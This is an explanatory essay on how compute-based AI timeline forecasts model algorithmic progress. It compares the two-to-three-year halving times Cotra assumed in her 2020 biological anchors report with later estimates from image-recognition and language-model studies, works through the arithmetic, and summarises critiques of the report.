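# Algorithmic progress in AI timeline forecasts: the rates assumed in 2020 and the rates measured since

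## How a compute-based forecast uses algorithmic progress

AI timeline forecasts are estimates of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. In a compute-based forecast, the forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a capable enough model, projects how much developers will be able to buy each year, and finds the first year in which they could buy enough. The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It is a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra's median date was 2050, meaning she thought transformative AI was as likely as not to arrive by then.

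Such a forecast also has to include a rate of algorithmic progress, because better methods reach the same result with less computation. Cotra assumed that the computation needed would halve roughly every two to three years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) later estimated a halving about every eight months. Over a decade or two, those rates lead to very different forecast dates.

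### The requirement and the budget

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The totals are so large that forecasters count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. A language model's training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) times the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text.

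Nobody knows how much training compute transformative AI would need, and estimating it is the most subjective part of the forecast. Cotra based her estimates on biology. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of her report for lay readers, Karnofsky describes the central case as a model about ten times the size of a human brain that learns by trial and error from tasks in which each try takes days, weeks or months of thinking. He estimates that this training would cost about a million trillion dollars at 2021 prices, far more than the world's total wealth. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, from the research institute Epoch AI, instead starts from a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's prediction error to its size and its training data. It extrapolates the curve to the point where a human judge could no longer tell the model's scientific writing from an expert's.

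Either route produces values spread over many orders of magnitude. Davidson (2023) points out in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* that Cotra's framework also allows for the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough with current ideas.

The budget is easier to estimate. Physical compute is the amount a developer spends on a training run multiplied by the number of operations a dollar buys. In Epoch AI's model, the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million and hardware provided 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which makes about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Growth rates multiply in the same way. On Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and the performance of AI chips per dollar rises 1.49-fold. The product is 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports for leading language models since 2020, though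 the match is partly luck because the chip figure covers only the years since 2023.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Most measurements also include gains from better training data, which researchers find hard to separate from gains in the algorithms themselves. The halving time is how long it takes for the compute needed to fall by half. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, Cotra's forecast is a rising line for the compute that developers can buy and a falling line for the compute they need, and the forecast date is where the lines cross. Because the forecast uses a range of possible values for the compute needed, there are many falling lines, and the probability for a given year is the share of them that the rising line has crossed by then.

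Strictly, that is the probability that a developer could afford the compute. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes Cotra's output this way. Using it to forecast when transformative AI will arrive requires assuming that computing power is the bottleneck. Karnofsky lists what else a developer would need, including researchers, experiments and some way of giving the model an enormous number of tries at the important tasks.

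Many forecasters prefer to keep the compute requirement fixed and count better methods as an increase in the compute budget instead. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a chosen base year. It estimates how much compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the base year's methods. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which updates Davidson's forecasting model with newer data, applies this to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. With methods improving about threefold a year since 2022, its effective compute is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about sixteen times its physical compute.

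The base year for algorithms is easy to lose track of. Davidson's median requirement for AI that can do all cognitive work is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, but the update lists the old model's setting as 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. If the compute required halves every eight months, two years of progress reduces it by a factor of eight, so the base year matters, though less than most of the other uncertainties.

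### Halving times and yearly factors

Authors quote rates of algorithmic progress in several units, and the comparison between 2020 and now is hard to follow without converting them. The rule is:

yearly factor = 2^(12 / halving time in months)

| Halving time | Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 1.26x | 0.10 | 10x |
| 30 months | 1.32x | 0.12 | 16x |
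| 24 months | 1.41x | 0.15 | 32x |
| 16 months | 1.68x | 0.23 | 181x |
| 9 months | 2.5x | 0.40 | about 10,000x |
| 8 months | 2.8x | 0.45 | about 33,000x |

The halving time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor. A rate of 3x a year is a halving time of about seven and a half months, and 4x a year is six months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three published estimates, one stated as eight months, one as about 4x a year and one as about 3x a year. They look more alike once converted to the same unit. Percentages can also mislead, because growth of 200 per cent a year is 3x.

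The last column shows why this one parameter can matter so much. Halving times of 36 and 24 months differ by only 0.15 in the yearly factor, but the gains differ by a factor of three after ten years and by a factor of 32 after thirty. With halving times of 30 and eight months, the gains differ by a factor of 2,048 after ten years. A developer whose methods had improved at the slower rate would need about two thousand times as much physical compute to match one whose methods had improved at the faster rate, or a two-trillion-dollar training run instead of a billion-dollar one.

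### The crossing date

If both rates stay constant, the date follows from a short formula. Let R be the requirement with base-year methods and C the compute of the largest training run in the base year. Physical compute grows by a factor g each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a. After t years a developer has C × g^t, and the requirement has fallen to R / a^t. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives:

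years = log(R / C) / log(g × a)

The number of years needed to close the gap is its size in orders of magnitude divided by the number of orders of magnitude that compute and algorithms together close each year.

How much an error in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress shifts a forecast depends on the forecaster's assumptions about spending and hardware, which determine the growth of physical compute. Davidson's requirement of 10^36 FLOP is 13 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's 10^23. If physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every 30 months, together they close this gap in 18 years. With a halving every eight months, they close it in a little over 12. If physical compute only doubles each year, closing the gap takes about 31 years at the slower algorithmic rate and about 17 at the faster one. The same correction to the algorithmic rate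 therefore moves the forecast by nearly six years in the first case and more than thirteen in the second.

In the formula, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by a fixed amount, about 1.4 years in the fourfold case with slow algorithmic progress, while an error in the growth rate stretches or shrinks the whole wait. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Cotra's report, emphasizes this difference, arguing that across about twelve orders of magnitude, the choice between her versions of the brain estimate matters little compared with a yearly rate. That seems right for an error of one order of magnitude, but estimates of the requirement differ by far more. Davidson considers 10^31 FLOP as an alternative to his 10^36, and in the same example those five orders of magnitude move the date by about seven years, more than the change in halving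 time did. Hadshar calls Cotra's model very sensitive to the requirement, which is unavoidable when the range of estimates is that wide.

Assuming constant growth simplifies a forecast, but the assumption breaks down over long periods, most clearly for spending. If training costs rose 3.5-fold a year from $61 million in 2023, they would pass one per cent of world output in about eight years. Epoch AI's model therefore slows the growth of spending as it nears a ceiling, somewhere between 0.0137 and 1.46 per cent of world output. Beyond that point, the compute budget grows only as fast as the economy and the hardware allow, and algorithmic progress has to close more of any remaining gap.

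The same model also limits total algorithmic progress. The median limit is about five orders of magnitude, a guess from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. If the halving time stayed at eight months, progress would reach that limit in about eleven years. Because limits like these rule out a simple formula, Epoch AI's researchers ran the model many times with different draws for each input, and counted the share of runs in which effective compute had passed the requirement by a given year.

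Davidson dropped constant growth for a different reason. In his model, the rates depend on research spending and on how much of the research AI systems have taken over, so progress speeds up as AI nears the target.

### What doubles every eight months

The eight-month figure describes only the algorithmic part of growth in effective compute. It is how long effective compute would take to double if every developer kept physical compute fixed and only the methods improved. People often repeat it as "effective compute doubles every eight months", which can be mistaken for the total growth rate. When Ho and colleagues give a doubling time for effective compute, they specify that they mean the doubling due only to algorithmic progress in pretraining, the first and general stage of training a language model. Later in the same paper, they use effective compute for the combined quantity, multiplying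 a gain of about 22,000-fold from algorithms since 2014 by roughly million-fold growth in physical compute to get a 22-billion-fold increase.

Effective compute grows much faster than algorithmic efficiency alone. In the Epoch AI figures that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold, doubling about every three and a half months. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* uses Epoch AI's figure of 4x to 5x a year for physical compute and gets about 12-fold for effective compute. "About tenfold a year" is a fair round number, though slightly low if physical compute keeps growing at the 5x a year on Epoch AI's current dashboard.

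Confusing algorithmic progress with total growth changes the crossing formula's result by years. At a total growth rate of 10.7x a year, closing the gap of 13 orders of magnitude takes under 13 years. A forecaster who mistook the eight-month doubling for total growth would get almost 29 years. Multiplying the 10.7x by algorithmic progress again would count the better methods twice and shorten the wait to under nine years.

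The forecast also assumes that algorithms multiply any amount of compute by the same factor, and that each year's factor compounds with the last. Ho and colleagues are wary of this assumption. They did not directly observe a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, in their data. The 22,000-fold figure comes from extending a yearly rate across nine years, and some improvements that help small models may do nothing for large ones.

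### Where the rates come from

Much of the evidence comes from comparisons of two designs for language models. The older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory), is a recurrent network, which processes text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of what came before. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, underlies current language models. It processes all the tokens in a passage together and learns which tokens are relevant to which others.

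One way to measure algorithmic progress is to fit a trend to published models, using each model's date, training compute and some score of its ability. The simplest version tracks the least compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability over time. More elaborate versions fit an equation that links performance, compute and date across all the models. This approach covers years of real progress at the scales developers actually used. But developers often don't disclose their training compute, and benchmarks go out of use before they can show a long trend. Worse, better methods and bigger training runs arrived together, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement each one caused. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI on this evidence adds that a model in which efficiency depends only on the date treats all laboratories as equally efficient at any moment, which they clearly are not.

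The other way is to retrain old and new methods on the same data and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same score on the same test. This can isolate the effect of a single change, such as replacing an LSTM with a Transformer, which a fitted trend does badly. These experiments are expensive, so researchers outside the large companies can usually afford to train only small models. If the newer design's advantage grows with compute, a ratio measured on small models will understate the gain in large ones. The experiments also cover only the changes that researchers thought to include. Cotra's main source in 2020 was a retraining study of image classifiers.

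## Measurements on image recognition in 2020 and 2022

Cotra relied on a retraining study by two OpenAI researchers, Hernandez and Brown (2020), titled *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. It found that training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a halving about every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to published results on the same task and found a halving about every nine months. Over ten years, the faster rate would reduce the compute needed by a factor more than fifty times larger than the slower rate would.

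### Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy

Both studies use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers test image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown took as their target the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 neural network whose ImageNet results set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. In their setup this was 79.1 per cent top-5 accuracy, meaning the correct label was among the network's five best guesses for that share of the test images.

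They trained open-source versions of about fifteen networks and recorded how many passes through the 1.28 million training images each one needed to match AlexNet. The number of passes, times the number of images, times the operations per image, gives the training compute. These networks each set a new record for the least compute:

| Network | Date | Passes needed | Billion operations per image | Gain over AlexNet |
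|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1x |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3x |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11x |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25x |
| EfficientNet-B0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44x |

The last gain is (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39), or 44. Most of it comes from needing 22 times fewer passes, since the computation per pass only halved. A factor of 44 is about 5.46 halvings, or one every 15.4 months over the 84 months the records span. Hernandez and Brown report this as 16 months. Over the same seven years, hardware improving at the original Moore's law rate, a doubling every two years, would have gained a factor of 11.

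Some of the choices behind this figure have little effect on it. Hernandez and Brown relied on EfficientNet-B0's developers for the number of passes instead of retraining the model, but ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain by June 2018 already gives a halving time of 15.7 months. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and counting only those 62 would reduce the total gain to 30-fold and lengthen the halving time to about 17 months.

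The training settings mattered more. The learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each step, originally fell in sudden drops, and many of the newer networks reached AlexNet's accuracy exactly at the first drop. Hernandez and Brown made the rate fall smoothly instead, which often improved measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, equivalent to one or two halvings, compared with five and a half in the whole trend.

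### The effect of a low target

By 2019 AlexNet's accuracy was low compared with that of newer networks, so measuring the compute needed to reach it missed much of what those networks did well. VGG-11 finished training well above AlexNet's accuracy, but needed 38 per cent more compute than AlexNet to match it. ResNet-50, which reached 92.9 per cent top-5 accuracy, needed about twice as much compute as the older GoogLeNet to reach AlexNet's level. It therefore never appears in the list of records, and by this measure there was no progress between September 2014 and April 2017.

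Hernandez and Brown think their figure is more likely too low than too high, for two reasons. First, AlexNet was the right size for its accuracy of 79.1 per cent, but many later networks were larger than that target required. When Hernandez and Brown shrank a ResNet to suit the target, it became 2.1 times as efficient. Second, researchers had tuned the later networks for their final accuracy rather than for how quickly they reached 79.1 per cent.

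Hernandez and Brown put more weight on AlexNet itself, which their method leaves out. They measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. No system had reached AlexNet's accuracy before AlexNet, and getting there by scaling up earlier methods might have taken an enormous amount of compute. They suggest that new capabilities like this could represent a gain of 100-fold or more. They did not measure this gain, but their argument bears directly on forecasts of transformative AI, which by definition no model has yet matched.

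*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), a short essay on these measurements, distinguishes how much less compute new methods need to match an old result from how much more compute old methods would need to match a new one. The two numbers are not necessarily equal, though people often treat them as the same. Hernandez and Brown measured the first, but effective compute, as forecasters use it, is closer to the second.

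To check whether the choice of target mattered, Hernandez and Brown repeated the exercise with ResNet-50's accuracy as the target. EfficientNet-B1 reached it about four years later with a tenth of the compute, which they report as a halving every 17 months. They were surprised that the two rates were so close. The check is weaker than it looks because it compares only two networks and the published figures conflict. The table OpenAI published with the study lists the networks' compute as 17 and 0.75 units, a ratio of 23 rather than 10. If the tenfold gain is the wrong figure, the halving time would be about a year.

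### Faster rates in translation and games

Hernandez and Brown also compared pairs of systems in other fields, and every pair gave a much faster rate than image recognition:

| Task | Older and newer system | Gain | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq, Transformer | 61x | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation | GNMT, Transformer | 9x | 1 year | 4 months |
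| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8x | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 (a video game) | OpenAI Five, its retrained version | 5x | 2 months | 25 days |

Each row is calculated from two data points. For the first row, Hernandez and Brown estimated that Seq2Seq, a recurrent network, took 4.0 × 10^19 operations to train. The Transformer's full training run took 3.3 × 10^18 operations, and it matched Seq2Seq about a fifth of the way through. The gain is therefore 4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18), or 61.

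The rates for games are the least reliable. In both cases one research group was improving its own recent system, and Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing this with the work of a whole field over several years. Some of OpenAI Five's original training also went into adapting to changes that the game's publisher made about every two weeks, so better methods don't explain the whole fivefold reduction. The period is uncertain too, because according to OpenAI's announcement the gap was three months, which would make the halving time 39 days.

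The translation result is harder to dismiss, because its 61-fold gain in three years is bigger than the 44-fold gain in image recognition over seven. If translation methods had then stopped improving for four years, the average halving time over the seven years would still have been about 14 months. The main reservation is that Hernandez and Brown chose tasks that had attracted heavy investment and on which everyone agreed progress had been large. The Transformer was also an unusually important invention, so a comparison that starts just before it and ends with it will give a fast rate.

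A forecaster in 2020 had one trend based on six data points over seven years, and several much faster rates, each calculated from only two data points. Hernandez and Brown suspected that the 16-month trend understated progress in the most advanced systems of the time, partly because of the translation and game results.

### A curve fitted to published results

Erdil and Besiroglu extended an earlier dataset of 124 computer vision models tested on ImageNet. They took each model's accuracy and date from the original paper and estimated its training compute, without retraining any models. They used at most three models per paper. They left out later re-implementations, whose reported accuracy they considered unreliable, and models designed by automated architecture search, which they expected to scale differently. Leaving out models designed by automated search would exclude EfficientNet-B0,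 the end point of the 2020 trend.

They then fitted an equation in which accuracy P depends on an effective compute budget C and an effective data budget D:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, so a shortage of either compute or data holds accuracy down. Effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, is:

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

A year of progress with the same physical compute adds α_year to C. Doubling the physical compute adds α_compute × ln 2. The halving time is how long progress takes to add as much as a doubling, which is ln 2 × α_compute / α_year. The fitted values are 0.154 for α_compute and 0.159 for α_year, which give a halving time of 0.67 years, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu report 8.95 months, which is the average from refitting the equation to many random resamplings of the data.

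Erdil and Besiroglu's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months, or 1.4x to about 10x per year. That is wide enough to include both the earlier study's 16 months and the fast end of Cotra's range. The dataset was small for an equation with this many parameters, and quite different parameter values fitted it almost equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too little data to estimate a changing one, and they warn that this assumption is not evidence that the rate was constant.

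The study uses the same equation to divide the credit for better accuracy between algorithms, compute and data. The shares depend on the order in which the three inputs are changed, so the study averages them over every possible order, a method known as Shapley values. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, algorithms account for 65 per cent of the improvement and compute for 35 per cent. Between AlexNet and the much larger ViT-e, the shares are 42 per cent for algorithms, 44 per cent for compute and 15 per cent for data. Epoch AI's summary of the study, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, rounds the overall split to 45 per cent each for algorithms and compute and 10 per cent for data.

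Compute accounts for a larger share of the gain in comparisons that start from later models. Between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, it accounts for half the gain and algorithms for a quarter. These shares also depend on how fast developers increased their spending, so algorithmic research may not have slowed down. Nearly all the algorithmic gains came from using compute more efficiently. The fitted improvement in the use of data was too small to distinguish from zero.

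### Sixteen months or nine

Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons for their faster rate, and the first is the low target. Early models can reach an easy target with a modest increase in compute, so later methods can save little. If the target is very hard, early models might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so nearly all the progress looks algorithmic. The fitted equation uses results at every level of accuracy, so it doesn't require choosing a target.

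Judging by their own numbers, this seems to explain little of the gap. In an appendix they estimate the halving time separately for each target, this time using top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's first guess. It is 7.7 months for a target of 60 per cent, 6.7 months for 80 per cent, 5.4 months for 84 per cent and 0.7 months for 88 per cent. The tenfold variation they emphasize comes almost entirely from the last target, which was about as high as any model had scored. For a target equal to AlexNet's top-1 accuracy, about 63 per cent, the estimate would still be between seven and eight months, far below 16.

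Their second reason is that better programming libraries let the same chips do more useful work, a gain they argue is hidden when old networks are retrained with modern software. Hernandez and Brown do exclude this gain, because they counted operations regardless of how long they took. But Erdil and Besiroglu also counted operations for some of their models. Faster software could lower their compute estimates only where they worked from training time, typically by assuming that the chips ran at 30 per cent of their maximum speed. This may explain some of the gap, though nobody has worked out how much.

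The two studies also treat data differently. Vision entries in OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public record of later improvements, may not use training images from outside ImageNet. The 44-fold gain therefore comes from better networks and training methods alone. Erdil and Besiroglu included models trained on far more images and gave the number of images its own term in their equation. The equation had no term for image quality, so any benefit from later researchers choosing better images would appear as algorithmic progress.

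Noise is the most likely explanation for much of the gap. Hernandez and Brown base their rate on six record-setting networks and give no interval for it. The other rate has an interval that spans a factor of seven. Epoch AI accepts in its summary that the two results are consistent, and the data can't show which is more accurate.

### From images to language

Neither study covers anything like a language model except the translation systems, and the models were tiny by later standards. Training AlexNet took about 2.7 × 10^17 operations in Hernandez and Brown's setup, while GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23, more than a million times as many. A test at AlexNet's level would not detect improvements that only help at large scale.

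Measuring every gain against AlexNet also makes forecasting harder. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes a series of language models that improves exponentially compared with one older design but not at all compared with another. Similarly, a long record of gains over AlexNet doesn't guarantee any gain over the best current network, which is the gain a developer could use.

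Vision results are also weak evidence about the value of better training data. ImageNet gave researchers a fixed set of images, so Hernandez and Brown's vision trend could not have included gains from better data. Developers of language models, by contrast, choose, filter and even generate their training text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may account for most of the recent gains in language models.

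Forecasters used the vision rates because for several years they had few other measurements. Cotra started from the 16-month halving time and lengthened it. Epoch AI took its baseline directly from Erdil and Besiroglu, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (a halving about every nine months), although the rest of its forecast is based on language models. Ho and colleagues later adapted the 2022 method to language models, but the vision estimate is still in use. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses it alongside language-model estimates to model whether AI could accelerate its own development, and notes that the published rates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

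## The 2020 biological anchors report: a halving every two to three years

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) based its rate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study that found a halving every 16 months, but used longer halving times of two to three and a half years. Cotra acknowledged that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress, and she had spent less time on it than on the model's other three main components (the 2020 requirement, hardware prices and spending).

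### Where the rate came from

Cotra explains her choice in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces. She started from Hernandez and Brown's retraining study of image classifiers. She also took from it a figure from outside machine learning, for commercial software that solves mixed integer programs. These are optimisation problems, such as scheduling, in which some of the answers must be whole numbers. On fixed hardware, the time the best packages needed to solve a standard set of problems halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017.

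Over 21 years, that rate compounds to a nearly 700,000-fold gain. This was the longest trend Cotra had, and a good reason to think that fast progress can last for decades. But it is a poor guide to training compute, because solving an optimisation problem with finished software has little in common with training a neural network.

Cotra's remaining source was *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 study by Katja Grace, which she chose not to examine in detail. Most of the work predated the deep learning boom and covered mainly tasks outside machine learning, and the results were hard to convert into a reduction in the compute needed for a fixed task. Cotra relied instead on Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy who knew the study. He thought its results were consistent with slightly slower progress, a halving every 13 to 36 months.

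The three figures provide less evidence than they appear to, because two come from one study and the third is a colleague's interpretation of another.

### Why she lengthened the halving time

Cotra thought these figures probably overstated how fast the compute needed for a transformative model would fall. One reason was that they came from narrow problems with simple, well-defined benchmarks, where large groups of researchers could try to improve results directly. Researchers can't do that for a transformative model because nobody has trained one, so any reductions in compute have to come indirectly, for example from a better design for image classifiers or language models that also helps with the larger task.

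The ImageNet trend, however, is a weak example of direct optimisation. Researchers had tuned the later networks for final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's score with little compute. Hernandez and Brown took this as a reason to think their rate was too slow, while Cotra thought the same trend was probably too fast.

Her other reason was that a transformative model might need progress on several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control. Suppose, for example, that each of the three takes a third of the training compute at first. If the compute for two of them halves every 16 months and the compute for the third halves every 36 months, the total falls 27-fold in ten years, an average halving time of about 25 months. The third skill then takes 90 per cent of the remaining compute.

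That would bring Hernandez and Brown's rate close to Cotra's. But it assumes that researchers improve each skill separately. If one general method reduced the compute needed for all three at the same rate, the total would fall at that rate too, and there would be no reason to lengthen the halving time.

Cotra adjusted the published halving times upward without a formula for how much. She said there was "massive room for judgment" and expected some readers to prefer adjusting them downward. Her fastest rate, a halving every 24 months, is about the middle of Christiano's range, while her slowest, a halving every 42 months, is outside it.

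### A rate and a cap for each anchor

Cotra's forecast used six hypotheses about the compute requirement, which she called anchors because each starts from a quantity in biology. She gave each anchor its own halving time and its own limit on how far better algorithms could reduce the requirement by 2100.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain does between birth and about age 32, roughly 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because existing models needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She then gave less probability to amounts of compute that companies could already have bought, which raised the median again.

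Three of the anchors assume a neural network that does about ten times as much computation per second as a human brain. They differ in the effective horizon, roughly the amount of experience the model needs before its trainers can tell how well it is doing. The median horizon is 32 seconds for the short anchor, about nine hours for the medium and about a year for the long.

The genome anchor assumes the same computation per second, a horizon of several years, and only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The evolution anchor uses the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons, which Cotra put at about 10^41 FLOP.

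| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Cap on total gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100x | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | 10^31 | 3 years | 100x | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000x | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000x | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000x | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000x | 10% |

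The weights are Cotra's probabilities for each anchor, and they add up to 90 per cent because she left 10 per cent for the possibility that the requirement was higher than any anchor implied. She assumed faster progress and a higher cap for the more demanding anchors, presumably because a very wasteful training process leaves more to improve.

The average halving time, weighted by these probabilities, is 2.4 years, or 29 months. This is equivalent to improvement by a factor of about 1.33 a year, close to the 30 per cent a year that Astral Codex Ten gives for her forecast.

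Cotra's rate was slow mainly because of the ImageNet figure she started from, rather than her adjustment to it. Her average works out at 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.23 for Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time on ImageNet and 0.45 for the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues later estimated for language models. If the eight-month figure is right, her adjustment accounts for about a third of her error and the ImageNet figure for the other two-thirds.

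The caps limit how much a faster rate can change the forecast. At the stated rates, the medium-horizon requirement reaches its cap around 2040, and all the others except evolution reach theirs by about 2050. With a halving every eight months and the same caps, the medium-horizon requirement would reach its cap in about 2027. It would then be a hundred times lower than at Cotra's rate, but the difference would shrink to nothing by 2040.

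In this simplified version of Cotra's model, correcting only the rate would make transformative AI more likely in the 2020s and 2030s but would hardly move a median of 2050. Moving the median much would also require raising the caps or changing some other input. Cotra's caps were as much a matter of judgment as her rates. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold gain in seven years. In orders of magnitude, that is about four-fifths of the total gain she allowed the short-horizon anchor over the next eighty years, although the two gains start from different baselines.

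### Progress outside the halving rate

The halving times cover only what Cotra called incremental progress, the steady improvement of architectures and learning algorithms. She separately considered breakthroughs, which she defined as advances that make training a transformative model broadly feasible when it had been impossible or astronomically expensive.

Breakthroughs therefore matter mainly for the 10 per cent of cases in which no anchor would be enough. Users of Cotra's model can set that probability separately for the first and last years of the forecast, and a fall between the two represents the chance of a breakthrough. For her own timelines, though, Cotra makes what she calls the "somewhat conservative" assumption that transformative AI doesn't arrive this century in those cases.

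This leaves no separate parameter for a breakthrough that cuts the compute needed for an already feasible training run by a factor of a thousand. A user would have to include the breakthrough in the halving time, where the cap would limit its effect, or lower the 2020 compute requirement to allow for it.

The model omits one large gain that Cotra identified. She expected researchers to find ways of teaching long tasks without training on many complete examples, for instance by breaking a task into parts or having people rate the intermediate steps. This would shorten the effective horizon. She thought these methods could more plausibly reduce it to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and wrote that a more accurate model would make short horizons more likely over time. Moving from the medium-horizon anchor to the short one lowers the median requirement about 3,000-fold, which is more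 than the total gain she allowed the medium-horizon anchor from algorithmic progress.

A smaller problem works in the opposite direction. In her 2020 requirement, she assumes that researchers get two to five years to develop a suitable design using the ideas of the time. Some of the improvement they make in those years may therefore count twice, once in the requirement and again in the halving rate. With a halving every two years, five years of progress reduces the requirement by less than a factor of six, so the double counting can't offset much of the omission.

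### The resulting forecast

With these inputs, Cotra's best guess was an 18 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50 per cent by 2050 and 80 per cent by 2100, according to the summary in *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. Her conservative settings gave 2 per cent by 2036 and her aggressive ones 45 per cent. Those settings change several assumptions at once, so the difference between them doesn't show how much the result depends on algorithmic progress. Other accounts give slightly different medians. Astral Codex Ten, for example, uses 2053.

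Cotra published all this as a draft and asked for comments in a 2020 post, *Draft report on AI timelines*. She said there that she had concentrated on the framework's structure and that the numbers were still "very much in flux". She also asked readers not to circulate the key graphs on their own. Two years later she moved her median to 2040.

### Objections to the input

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things, investigating brains and evolution at length but basing her whole forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers. Nostalgebraist praised her for admitting this but thought it was a reason to trust the results less.

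Saying that the estimate rests on one paper is only slightly unfair, because Cotra took little from Grace. Her best defence is that she disclosed the weakness and published a spreadsheet in which anyone could change the rate, though this doesn't help readers decide what the rate should be. Nostalgebraist didn't argue that the rate was too slow, so the objection alone supported wider uncertainty rather than an earlier date.

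Algorithmic progress was also a side issue for Nostalgebraist, who mainly argued that Cotra's model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Astral Codex Ten rejects that claim, because a model can depend on an assumption and still be useful for calculating a date from it. But it accepts the broader point that a complicated model's result can depend on one or two poorly supported numbers, and concludes that the number that mattered was the rate of algorithmic progress.

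In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said he expected algorithmic progress to be faster than Cotra had assumed. He also thought her model was overconfident because it treated variables such as hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency as single fixed values rather than as distributions that change over time.

In the earlier example, where physical compute doubles every year, the wait fell from about 31 years to about 17 when the compute required halved every eight months instead of every 30. A forecaster who thinks the faster rate has a one-in-five chance should therefore give the earlier date the same chance, but entering 30 months as a fixed value gives that date no chance, however unsure the forecaster is about the rate.

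Cotra partly addressed this with her conservative and aggressive settings, which show a wide range of outcomes. But she didn't assign them probabilities, so they didn't affect her best guess. Her uncertainty about the compute requirement was also wide enough to give early dates some probability anyway. Astral Codex Ten suggests that distributions for the other inputs would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input. Hobbhahn had two more years of data than Cotra when he guessed that the rate was too slow, but his point about fixed values didn't depend on that data.

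Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI Futures Project, admired the report and thought every discussion of timelines should start from it. But he thought the 2020 compute requirement was too high and worried that it would fall faster than Cotra projected, partly because benchmarks miss new capabilities. The ImageNet trend, for example, left out the gain from AlexNet itself. Transformative AI would also be a new capability, so progress toward it might look more like the invention of AlexNet than like the later savings in compute.

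Cotra could answer that an advance of that kind counts as a breakthrough, which her halving rate deliberately excludes. But in her model, breakthroughs did almost nothing to bring the median forward. The stronger reply is that nobody had measured the gain from new capabilities. Hernandez and Brown's suggestion of 100-fold or more was a guess, and a forecaster could justify almost any rate by adding enough unmeasured progress.

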